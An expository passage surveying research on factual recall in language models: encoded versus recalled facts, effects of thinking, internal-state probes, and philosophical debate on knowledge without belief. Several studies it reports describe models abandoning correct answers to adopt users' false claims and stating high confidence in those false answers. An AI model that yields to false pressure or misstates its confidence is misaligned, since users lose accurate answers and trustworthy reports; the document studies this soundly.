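In the true-or-false tests by Ling and colleagues, 66% of the forced answers were right. The correction for guessing attributes 32 of those 66 points to an ability to work out the answer and the other 34 to luck, so a single right answer was about as likely to be a lucky guess as not. Luck is a much weaker explanation when the model answers an open question with an uncommon name. Even then, an evaluator can't tell from that one answer whether the model recalled the name or inferred it from the question, as a model could with the Gadsden Purchase.

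If forced answers are right about 11% of the time, as with Qwen3-8B, a user without an answer key should assume that a forced answer is wrong unless another source confirms it. Confident wording is little help. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined answers that models gave without being asked how sure they were, and found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but unhedged ones were still wrong 40.2% of the time.

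A large set of forced answers is more informative than a single one. If the model's accuracy is clearly above a realistic guessing baseline, it had some information about the questions it declined, even though the evaluator can't tell which right answers were lucky. On the harder logic test, GPT-5.4-nano got 52.5% of roughly 350 forced answers right, which is too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

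An instruction to guess makes the model give the answer it ranks highest after "I don't know". If a wrong name ranks above the right one for that question, the model will guess wrong, even if a different question would have elicited the right name. Accuracy no better than chance therefore doesn't prove that the facts are missing from the model's weights.

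## Can a model store a fact that it fails to state?

One way to test whether a model has stored a fact is to give it the passage that probably contained the fact in its training data, cut off just before the answer, and let it continue. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) reports the results of this test for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, along with the model's answers to ordinary questions about each one. A model may answer wrongly because it never stored the fact (the title's "empty shelf") or because it stored the fact but can't recall it (the "lost key"). The paper's benchmark, WikiProfile, is meant to distinguish these two cases.

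One of the facts concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. One test of encoding gives the model the start of the Wikipedia article, up to the word "bassist", to continue. The other gives it the same passage and then asks who the bassist was. The tests of knowledge leave out the passage. A direct question asks for the bassist's name, and a reverse question names Paterson and asks for the band. Each question has two wordings, one close to the article and one conversational.

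Each model answered every question eight times. If c of the answers are right and i are wrong, the question's grade is:

g = c / (c + i)

A model passes a question if g is above 0.5. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tests, and as known only if the model passes all four knowledge questions. One pass is enough for encoding because it shows that the answer is in the model, whereas a failure may only mean that the prompt didn't bring it out. Knowing requires passing all four because a model that knows who the bassist was should be able to answer however the question is worded, and in either direction.

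The researchers tested 13 models with and without thinking, which is text a model writes to reason before it answers. They always tested encoding without thinking, so that a model couldn't work out the answer. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but never known | Share of unrecalled facts that thinking recovered |
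|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 4% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But without thinking, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts despite having encoded them. GPT-5 had encoded nearly nine in ten of the facts it failed to state without thinking, so a wrong first answer on this material is poor evidence that the fact is missing.

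Encoding and knowing are judged by different standards, which exaggerates the gap between them. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would encode 1 − 0.1², or 99%, of the facts but know only 0.9⁴, or 66%. Real results aren't independent, so the actual distortion is smaller. Leaving out the reverse questions gives a fairer comparison. GPT-5 passed both wordings of the direct question for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. Its failure on the other 17% or so is a substantial recall problem, but only about half the size of the headline figure.

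The passages may also help a model infer an answer it hasn't stored. They average about 100 words and contain many related names and dates. The researchers excluded facts that were easy to guess, and Gemma 3 1B completed few of the passages correctly, so the context doesn't reveal the answers to every model. A stronger model could still infer more from the clues. Testing passages about events after the models' training would show how often the context alone is enough.

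### Where recall fails

Recall fails most often for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) instead attributes errors on obscure topics to limited storage. It found that models recalled scholarly references better if they were larger and if their training data covered the topic more often. These two factors accounted for about 60% of the variation across 16 models. The study measured only recall, so it can't distinguish facts that a model never stored from those it failed to retrieve. But many scholarly references are far more obscure than anything on Wikipedia, so the 95% to 98% figure probably doesn't extend to them.

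The direction of the question also affects whether a model can state a fact. For facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones. Earlier researchers called this weakness the reversal curse and often took it to mean that a model trained on "A is B" doesn't learn that B is A. But when Calderon and colleagues offered four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. The models recognised the band's name among the options more reliably than they produced it.

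Rewording a question made no detectable difference in any of 104 comparisons. The tests compared overall results, so a new wording might still get a model to state a particular fact, but rewording will probably help little on average.

### Why thinking helps

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but only about 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The second range is imprecise for the best models because they had few unencoded facts (only about 100 for GPT-5). Thinking also made the models fail to recall some facts they had recalled without it, so the net gain is slightly smaller than these figures suggest.

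Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking may make a model's answers more varied, which raises the chance that at least one is right. It may let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it may help the model recall the answer it has stored.

More varied answers could raise the number of right answers to a question from zero out of eight to two, but not to seven or eight. In most of the models trained to think, thinking raised both the share of questions with at least one right answer and the share with nearly all answers right, so variety can't be the main explanation for those models. Gemma 3 had no such training, and the researchers only prompted it to reason step by step. Its three larger versions then gave at least one right answer to more questions but were consistently right on fewer, which is what greater variety would produce.

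Inference is harder to rule out. A model that hasn't stored where Oasis played their first show might still infer the right answer if it knows that the band formed in Manchester and that a Manchester club called the Boardwalk hosted new bands. Calderon and colleagues argue that if thinking helped through inference, it should also help with facts the model hasn't encoded, but it helped mainly with encoded ones. They concede that a model missing one fact may also be missing the related facts it would need to infer it. They also argue that each question asks for a single fact and needs no chain of reasoning. Better recall is therefore a more likely explanation than inference, but some of the recovered answers could be good guesses based on related facts.

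In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated which part of thinking improves accuracy. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This meaningless filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. The model's own reasoning reached 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions, so the filler provided most of the improvement when the model gave a single answer.

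Writing the sentence only once helped less, which suggests that the filler's length matters. Each extra token gives the model another round of calculation before it answers. But on SimpleQA-Verified, the results got worse once the filler went beyond about 2,000 tokens.

The content of the reasoning matters more when a model gets many tries. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that Gemini had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. These facts recovered most of the gain in coverage and worked clearly better than filler of the same length. The researchers call this effect factual priming: recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall.

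In the researchers' example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also succeeded with thinking off when the researchers supplied the list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth. This example is less clear than the overall results, because counting along the list is partly a way of working out the answer.

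Recalling related facts can also mislead a model. On SimpleQA-Verified, Gemini's final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact in its reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of that difference arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between answers to the same question.

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Ma and Hewitt compared the effect of reasoning with that of telling a model to reason. On TriviaQA, reasoning raised the score of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, from 45.2% to 60.1%. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised it further, to only 61.2%. For GPT-5.2, which was already reasoning, the same instruction raised the score from 90.8% to 91.5%. Across four models and two question sets, the instruction raised scores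 by an average of 0.8 points.

Training can also improve recall. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for right answers given without reasoning, then tested them on facts that the training questions hadn't covered. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, rose from 30% to 46%. Across the models, training corrected about 52% of wrong answers when the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times in 128 samples taken before training, but only 6% to 13% when it had never appeared. The models could hardly have learned the tested facts from other questions, so at least some of those facts must have been in the weights before training. Part of the gain may come from learning what kind of answer to give. Accuracy barely changed on the harder SimpleQA.

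### Measuring hidden knowledge

WikiProfile uses what a model writes to infer what it has stored. Researchers can also read the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) use the term "hidden knowledge" for cases where those states rank right answers above wrong ones more reliably than the model's outputs do.

They score knowledge of a question by pairing every right answer with every plausible wrong one. A scoring method gives each answer a number, and the question's score is:

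K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

Unlike a test of a single reply, K measures whether the model ranks right answers above wrong ones. A score of 1 means that every right answer, including different names for the same thing, ranks above every wrong one.

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from the model and added the correct one by hand if it was missing. They compared three scores based on the model's outputs with one from a probe of its internal states. Two of the output scores used the model's probability of writing the answer. The third, P(True), measured how strongly the model favoured replying that an answer was correct when shown that answer.

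One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. There were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Ranking by probability put the correct answer higher in three of the eight pairs, P(True) did so in five, and the probe in all eight. But the probe gave "Volvo Buses" only a 46.5% chance of being correct, so a perfect ranking doesn't mean that the internal states clearly mark an answer as true.

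The probe's average K was higher than the best output score's for every model and type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. If the best output score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, a relative gap of 40% would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly. Llama's gap was small because P(True) worked well on it. Showing Llama the answer and asking whether it was right therefore revealed much of what it failed to produce.

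For 7.2% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right and the correct answer had a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. Asking the model repeatedly would practically never have produced these answers. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they added the missing correct answers to the list, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

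### Recognition and the probe

These tests show the model the right answer, so they measure recognition rather than recall. A person may pick James Gadsden's name from a list without being able to produce it, perhaps because the other names look wrong. The researchers also trained the probe with labelled answers, so it might have learned something about the questions that the model itself hadn't stored.

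*Inside-Out* answers the second objection through the probe's design and training. The probe is a simple linear classifier, and the researchers trained it on 2,000 other questions after removing overlaps between the training and test facts. It could learn how the model's states differ between right and wrong answers in general, but not who is married to whom. Its performance was nearly the same with half the training data.

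On recognition, they reply that the probe has to rank all the candidates for the same question. A probe that detected only the model's uncertainty could label many separate statements correctly, but it couldn't rank the right spouse above all the others. The counts they report imply an average of more than 200 different wrong answers for each question about a spouse, so a random order would put the right answer first less than once in 200 times.

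This makes pure luck implausible, but it doesn't rule out partial knowledge. The internal states might reflect only that a name fits the nationality or period of the person in the question, which would move the right answer up the list even if the model hadn't stored the marriage. The comparison also somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained for the task and the output scores weren't. The 40% gap is therefore good evidence that the models hold information that their replies don't use, but weaker evidence that they hold the complete fact.

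In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and when training moved on to unrelated material, their ability to confirm it lasted longer than their ability to state it. A model that recognises an answer but can't recall it may therefore have learned the fact only weakly.

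Davidson and colleagues also found a reason to distrust recognition tests. When they retrained the models with a new answer to the same question, the models stated the new answer but confirmed both the old and the new. A user therefore learns less from a yes to "Is it James Gadsden?" than from asking for the name and getting it.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used a test that falls between recognition and recall, giving the model only the first token of the right answer and letting it finish. Across 16 open models, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the wrong responses to questions with answers longer than one token. Hearing the first sound of a word similarly helps people who can't quite remember it.

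The first token is also a hint, because a model told that an Olympic host city starts with P can guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore compared each right start with a wrong start that suited the same type of answer and that the model had considered about equally likely. Four models continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one for 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with 50% by chance. The models had some information about the right answer beyond the hint, but the effect was modest, and a wrong start changed their answers about as often as a right one.

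The models rarely found the right start without help. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers tried 36 possible first characters and picked the result in which the model was most confident. This helped little because the model was usually more confident in its own wrong start. So a user who says "It begins with J" supplies the part of the answer that the model is worst at finding.

### Time to think and insistence

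Experiments show that time to think helps models recall facts, but there is little evidence that insistence alone does. Reasoning added about 15 points to GPT-OSS-20B's trivia score, and even filler text helped Gemini. By contrast, Tran's short re-asks corrected almost no trivia answers. Yang and colleagues found that taking the most common of 32 answers also brought only marginal gains, because a model whose most likely answer is wrong usually repeats it.

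Insistence could still help indirectly if it makes a model reason before its second reply when it hadn't before its first. The reasoning would then account for most of the improvement, and the user could get the same benefit by asking for it at the start. In the Gadsden exchange, "List what you know about the purchase, then answer" would give the model time and related facts without suggesting that "I don't know" was the wrong reply. The model could still infer a correct answer from the purchase's name.

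For 12% of the WikiProfile facts, GPT-5 had encoded the fact but still failed to recall it after thinking. Calderon and colleagues didn't test whether pressing the model with a follow-up message would then elicit any of these facts.

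## What remains of the right answer after a model gives it up?

Suppose a model correctly names James Gadsden, the user insists the answer is Franklin Pierce, and the model agrees. The wrong answer doesn't show that the fact is missing from the model. A conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so if they stored the fact before the user objected, they still store it afterwards, even if the model no longer gives the right answer.

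In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj tested when a model returns to a right answer it has given up. They started with 1,500 factual questions and kept, for each model, only those it answered correctly in two different wordings, which makes lucky guesses unlikely. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, answered 313 correctly both times. In up to four messages, the researchers then contradicted the model, claimed to be certain, insisted, and finally cited a trusted reference, naming the same false answer each time. Llama adopted the false answer on 300 of the 313 questions. Whenever it did, the researchers stopped and saved the conversation.

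They could then continue each saved conversation in several ways without one test affecting another. For their most careful comparison, they used conversations about a separate set of 300 questions and ended each one with the original question and "Answer now from your own knowledge, disregarding any prior claims." Only the earlier part of the conversation varied.

| What came before the final question | Llama 3.2 3B, right (of 46) | Qwen 3.5 4B, right (of 31) | DeepSeek-R1 8B, right (of 34) |
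|---|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 16 | 27 | 30 |
| The question and the model's right first answer | 32 | 31 | 34 |
| The question and "I have noted the question." | 42 | 30 | 33 |
| Nothing (a fresh chat) | 41 | 29 | 32 |

With the full conversation, Llama gave the right answer 16 times, the false one 17 times and neither 13 times. When a neutral exchange replaced the argument, it was right 42 times. That version didn't contain the answer, so the model must have recalled nearly all the facts it had seemed to lose.

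Surprisingly, Llama did worse when the conversation contained its own right answer (32) than when it contained no answer (42). This may be because the final message told the model to disregard prior claims, and the only prior claim was correct. But the gap between 32 and the fresh chat's 41 could be due to chance. The figure of 16 is also unstable, since an earlier run under slightly different conditions gave 7.

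The other models did not show the same benefit from removing the argument. For Qwen and DeepSeek, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Six larger models, run on outside companies' servers, gave 79 of 87 right answers in the same chat and 75 of 87 in a fresh one. These models had little room to improve, because they usually returned to the right answer once the prompt told them to set the user's claims aside. They could have copied their own first answer in the same chat, but that can't be the only explanation, because they did nearly as well in fresh chats.

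### Wording and history

The wording of the pressure strongly affected how often models adopted the false answer. Dutta and colleagues compared a standard contradiction with 12 other messages, ranging from "I might be misremembering" to an appeal to an official source. On average, the other messages lowered adoption by 13 points in Qwen 3.5 4B, 22 in Llama and 29 in DeepSeek. In Qwen, the effect of individual messages ranged from a 22-point decrease to an 8-point increase.

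Llama also returned to the right answer within the same chat more often after milder disagreement. It did so in 32 of 47 cases when the user had only said things like "I may be mistaken", compared with 24 of 300 after the four forceful messages in the main experiment.

The wording of the later question may matter too. Qwen correctly said that Tyra Banks created *The Tyra Banks Show*, then accepted the user's claim that Kimberly Williams-Paisley did. It named Banks again when the researchers repeated the question, but named Williams-Paisley when they reworded it. Across 199 such conversations, Qwen was right 93% of the time when the researchers repeated the question immediately and 65% when they reworded it after five unrelated exchanges. The delay could account for some of that drop.

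Llama sometimes failed without continuing to agree with the user. In one chat, it correctly said that Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated in Sarajevo, then switched to Belgrade under pressure from the user. When asked again in the same chat, it mentioned Sarajevo but declined to commit to it, which the graders counted as a failure. In a fresh chat, it confidently answered "Sarajevo".

The probability Llama gave the right answer, relative to the false one, also partly recovered. The researchers subtracted the false answer's average log-probability per token from the right answer's, so a positive margin favours the right answer. In 41 conversations, the margin averaged 3.70 before the pressure and −4.16 when Llama adopted the false answer. It rose to 1.07 when the researchers asked again in the same chat and to 3.50 when they asked in a fresh one.

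Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, found that merely withdrawing the pressure rarely undoes its effect. In tests of seven open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, a user argued for a wrong option with growing insistence, and Shnaidman then tried several remedies. An admission by the user, an instruction to disregard the user's claims, and a request that the model check its own answer each restored normal behaviour in only two or three of the 14 combinations of model and question set. Removing the argument restored it in all 14, but this is almost guaranteed because the model then receives nearly the same input as before.

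Shnaidman's standard is strict because a model that chooses the right option still fails if the user's wrong option keeps more probability than it had originally. But many of the remaining effects were large. On one question set, Mistral-7B still gave the user's option 66 points more probability than normal after the user asked it to ignore the argument. Dutta and colleagues probably saw better recovery in Qwen partly because they used only facts it had already gotten right twice.

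A fresh chat can restore an answer that a model gave up, but it can't be expected to supply one that the model never gave. It corrected none of Tran's 81 persistent trivia errors. Fresh chats also discard good corrections. Whenever a model changed its answer, Dutta and colleagues asked it the question again in two fresh chats and kept the result only if both agreed. This removed the last 2 false answers in 200 cases, but when the user's correction was genuine, it cut the number of right answers from 163 of 200 to zero.

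### Where the user's view displaces the answer

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which updates the model's internal state. Using a technique called the logit lens, researchers can apply the model's final scoring step to the state at an earlier layer and see which answer would score highest if the model stopped there.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the opinion 64% of the time on average. In the first ten layers of Llama 3.1 8B, neither the right answer nor the user's had a clear lead. Without the opinion, a preference for the right answer developed from about layer 16. With the opinion, no strong preference for the right answer formed, and the user's option took the lead at about layer 19.

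"Overridden" is slightly misleading, because the right answer never became dominant. The opinion also came with the question, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to an answer the model has already given. Wang and colleagues reduced agreement with the opinion by replacing the model's internal state with one from a run without it. But they did this at layer 32, the model's last, so the swap shows little about where the opinion first took effect.

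In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) made similar swaps at every layer. They used questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly when asked alone but wrongly after the user gave an opinion. At about layer 12, the opinion began to affect the state from which the model produces its answer, but the answer emerged only from layer 17. The logit lens misses the earlier stage because the information is not yet in a form that the scoring step can use.

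A few attention heads, components that carry information between parts of the text, carried the opinion. When the researchers disabled these heads, most of the agreement with the wrong opinion disappeared and the model gave many more right answers, although the opinion was still in its input. Accuracy on questions without an opinion hardly changed. This is good evidence that the model could still find the right option. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, more heads carried the opinion.

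Asking "Are you sure?" seems to work differently from stating an opinion. Of the ten early attention heads that most influenced the changed answer after "Are you sure?", only four were among the top ten for a stated opinion. Three other ways of stating an opinion shared eight of that top ten. Several of the heads specific to "Are you sure?" strongly encoded the model's original right answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it.

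That doesn't show that the model was still recalling the fact, because its right answer was already in the conversation and the heads could have picked it up from there. The models also had to answer immediately. In Lee's experiments, letting models reason first made corrections more common.

These mechanisms may differ in larger models, or even in others of similar size. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared agreement on facts with agreement on opinions and found that Gemma-3-12B represented the two more similarly than Llama-3.1-8B did. Dutta and colleagues also tried swapping internal states but restored none of 13 abandoned answers. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 23%.

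Alternatively, a model may still favour the right answer but give the user's answer to please them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They told each model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both cases. The same claim shifted answers more when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source.

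The researchers conclude that models give unsupported claims too much weight as evidence. This explanation fits the results better than a deliberate attempt to please the user. However, the test is weakened because the researchers told the models in both conditions that the score depended only on correctness, which may have removed any reason to please the user even when the user could see the answer.

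If a model gives up right answers because it is updating on new information, it will be hard to stop this without also making the model less willing to accept corrections. Claude Opus 5 adopted suggestions from the user 21% of the time and from a credible source 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Half of these suggestions were right, so Opus also rejected many useful corrections.

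### Four confidence signals

A measure of confidence might show that a model can still recall an answer it has given up, or that an answer is only a guess. In *Not One Belief*, Tran compared four such measures on the same conversations.

Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. Sequence likelihood comes from the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the model gives to the n tokens of its answer:

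L = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a likelihood of √0.36, or 0.6. The third measure is P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true.

The fourth is a probe:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−v·h))

Here h is the model's internal state, averaged over the answer's tokens and rescaled, and v is a set of weights. Tran chose the weights that best predicted whether first answers were right and kept them fixed for the rest of the conversation. The table shows how the four signals changed on average after a second message to Qwen2.5-7B.

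| Second message | Stated confidence | Sequence likelihood | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request to answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| "Yes, that's correct", then a request to answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| The right answer, with a contradiction | −0.15 | +0.09 | 0.00 | +0.17 |
| A wrong answer, with a contradiction | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.26 | −0.03 |

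Stated confidence fell after every message, even when the user agreed with the model, or when the user supplied the right answer and accuracy rose. Likelihood rose when the model repeated itself, presumably because words already in the conversation are easier to predict. Stated confidence and likelihood therefore can't both measure one underlying confidence.

The probe's score tracked the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct. The score rose by 0.64 when the model replaced a wrong answer with the right one, as a measure of truth should, but it also rose by 0.38 when the model kept a wrong answer after being asked again. Repetition may be part of the reason, since the score rose by 0.40 when the model repeated the wrong answer word for word.

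Tran initially got this result by scoring the same questions used to fit the probe. On new questions, the rise for wrong answers that the model kept was still 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 in Llama-3-8B, but four other models did not show the rise consistently.

Tran also measured how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second column below covers answers the model gave after the user contradicted it with a wrong answer.

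| Signal | First answers | Answers after the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Only P(True) was reliable both times. In the 30 cases where Qwen gave up a right answer under this pressure, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average, so its average for the new answers was at most about 0.15. The model wrote the user's answer but, when asked directly, rated it as probably false. *Not One Belief* reports this comparison for only one model, but the result suggests that some information about the right answer remains after a model changes its answer. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) similarly reports that models generally challenged false statements less often when the statements were part of another request than when asked whether they were true.

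Stated confidence did not indicate that an answer was wrong in *Knowledge After Collapse*, where Llama and Qwen reported at least 80% confidence in 123 of 124 false answers they gave under pressure.

None of this directly separates recall from guessing. Tran compared the signals with whether an answer was right, and a lucky guess counts as right. A model can also give an answer a high likelihood because the answer is common, as small numbers are in mathematics problems. A more direct test would look only at right answers and compare the signals when the model has encoded the relevant fact with the signals when it has not.

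### Predicting which answers a model will give up

A model's confidence in its first answer partly predicts whether it will give that answer up. Lee measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen option before the user challenged it. When Qwen3-4B wrote long replies, its confidence was higher for the kept answer in about 80% of pairs made up of one right answer it kept and one it gave up (an AUROC of 0.80). With short replies, the AUROC was 0.75.

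Adding a probe of the model's internal state before the first answer raised these figures to 0.84 and 0.80. Lee found a similar gain in one run with OLMo-2 but none in a smaller run, which contained only 58 abandoned right answers. On its own, the probe was never significantly better than confidence.

Uncertainty about the first answer can't explain all caving, because a model sometimes gives up right answers in which it had high first-turn confidence. With long replies, Qwen3-4B gave up 11.3% of the right answers in which it had at least 90% confidence, only slightly less than the 13.6% it gave up overall. Most of its right answers presumably had high confidence, so predicting from confidence which ones it will give up depends largely on small differences near the top of the scale.

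## When does a correct guess count as knowledge?

In "Knowledge: By Examples" (1966), the philosopher Colin Radford described a man who gives correct answers while denying that he knows them. As Ambardekar's *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief* retells it, Tom quizzes Jean, a French Canadian, on English history. Jean sincerely says he knows none. He needs prompting, hesitates and is fairly certain his answers are wrong, but he gets five out of ten right, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth I. When Tom tells him this, Jean says he may have picked the date up on a Shakespeare course.

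Most philosophers think that nobody can know something without believing it. Radford concluded that Jean knew the date because he remembered it, even though he took his answer for a guess and so neither believed it nor was sure of it. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, quote Radford's later explanation that remembering here means Jean gives the right answers because he once learned them, and not by fluke.

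Luck alone is a poor explanation for Jean's score. If each question had 50 plausible answers, someone guessing blindly would get at least five out of ten right less than once in a million attempts. A bigger worry is that Tom's prompts may have given away the answers, as the questioners of the horse Clever Hans did without meaning to. The example works only if the prompts revealed nothing.

### Does the examinee believe his answer?

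D. M. Armstrong, an Australian philosopher, replied that people like Jean do believe what they say. Armstrong's argument, as Sanyal describes it in *Knowledge and Belief*, compares three men who all think they are guessing the year Elizabeth died. The first once learned the right date, and his guess comes from that memory. The second learned a wrong date and guesses that. The third also learned a wrong date, but he misremembers it and happens to say 1603.

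The second man's answer is false, so it can't be knowledge. Armstrong says he has an unconscious belief, because he took the date in and kept it. The first man differs only in having had a better teacher, so he must have an unconscious belief too. The third man has a true belief, but he doesn't know the date, because two errors happened to cancel out.

Timothy Williamson argues similarly in MIT's *Timothy Williamson, “Knowledge and belief”* (2015), a set of excerpts for students. Kerry and Terry each once read a different history of China, and both have forgotten doing so. In a quiz, answers pop into their heads, and both regard them as random guesses. Kerry's answers are all correct because her book was good, and Terry's are all wrong because his was full of mistakes. Williamson reasons that if Kerry unconsciously knows her answers, then Terry unconsciously believes his, so Kerry must believe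 hers too.

This argument shows that Kerry and Terry should be described in the same way, but not necessarily as having beliefs. A defender of Radford could say that Terry has stored misinformation without believing it. Kerry would then have stored correct information without believing it, which is close to what Radford said about Jean.

Others deny that Jean knows the date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the usual reason: Jean has no justification for believing his answer. Ambardekar poses a dilemma. If Jean has good grounds for doubting his answer, they undermine whatever evidence he has. If he has no such grounds, his doubt is irrational, and it seems odd to credit someone who reasons so badly with knowledge.

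Jean did have good grounds for doubt, because half of his answers were wrong and he couldn't tell 1603 from his five mistakes until Tom confirmed it. A user who has no answer key is in the same position when pressing a chatbot for answers. Even if the model "knows" the fact in Radford's sense, the user doesn't learn it just by reading the answer.

The word "knowledge" may also have a looser sense. The encyclopedia mentions that someone who asks how many students know the capital of Austria may simply want the number who answer "Vienna", whatever their reasons. Most benchmark scores for language models use this sense, in which every correct guess counts as knowledge.

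### What people say about such cases

Radford and his critics disagreed about how English speakers use "know" and "believe", but for decades nobody surveyed English speakers to find out. In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) presented five stories to passers-by on a university campus and asked each person one question. In the story based on Radford's, Kate has memorised the date of Elizabeth I's death and recited it to a friend hours before an exam. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, she panics, can't recall the date, decides to guess and writes "1603", which is correct.

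Of the 30 people asked whether Kate knew the date, 87% said yes, but only 37% of another 30 said she believed it. The wording mattered a lot, since 77% of a third group agreed that she *thought* Elizabeth died in 1603. Across all five stories, 77% of respondents attributed knowledge and 41% attributed belief. Of 40 people asked directly whether someone can know a thing without believing it, 21 said yes.

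Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel propose that knowing something is a capacity to get it right, while believing it is a tendency to act and think as if it were true. A juggler may be able to juggle six balls and still drop them on most attempts. Similarly, Kate can produce the date but, for that minute, may lack the tendency to act and think as if it were right. This is close to the distinction between what a model can do and what it does under one set of conditions.

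Rose and Schaffer first confirmed the finding with a better design, asking the same people both questions. Of 35 participants, 18 said that Kate knew the date but didn't believe it. Rose and Schaffer then argued that these participants had the wrong kind of belief in mind. A sleeping person still believes thousands of things, in the sense that the information is available for later use. Kate believes the date in the same sense, and panic only masks her belief, as packing material can keep a fragile glass from breaking.

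To test this, they asked a new group whether Kate still believed the date "in the sense that she still held the information in her mind", even if she couldn't access it. This time, 28 of 46 people said she both knew and believed the date, and 9 said she only knew it. But that wording practically defines belief as storage, so it isn't surprising that people who thought the date was stored said yes. Another version is more convincing because it left the question about Kate unchanged. The researchers added a classmate, Dave, who was sleeping through the exam, and asked about his beliefs first. Of 53 people, 25 said that Kate both knew and believed the date, and 10 said that she only knew it.

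Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2013) distinguish thin belief from thick belief in *Belief through thick and thin*. Thin belief requires only representing and storing information as true, while thick belief adds something, such as openly agreeing with the information or caring about it. They think knowledge requires only thin belief. They remark that it may sound odd to say that a computer "believes" the information it represents, but less odd to say that it thinks so "on some level".

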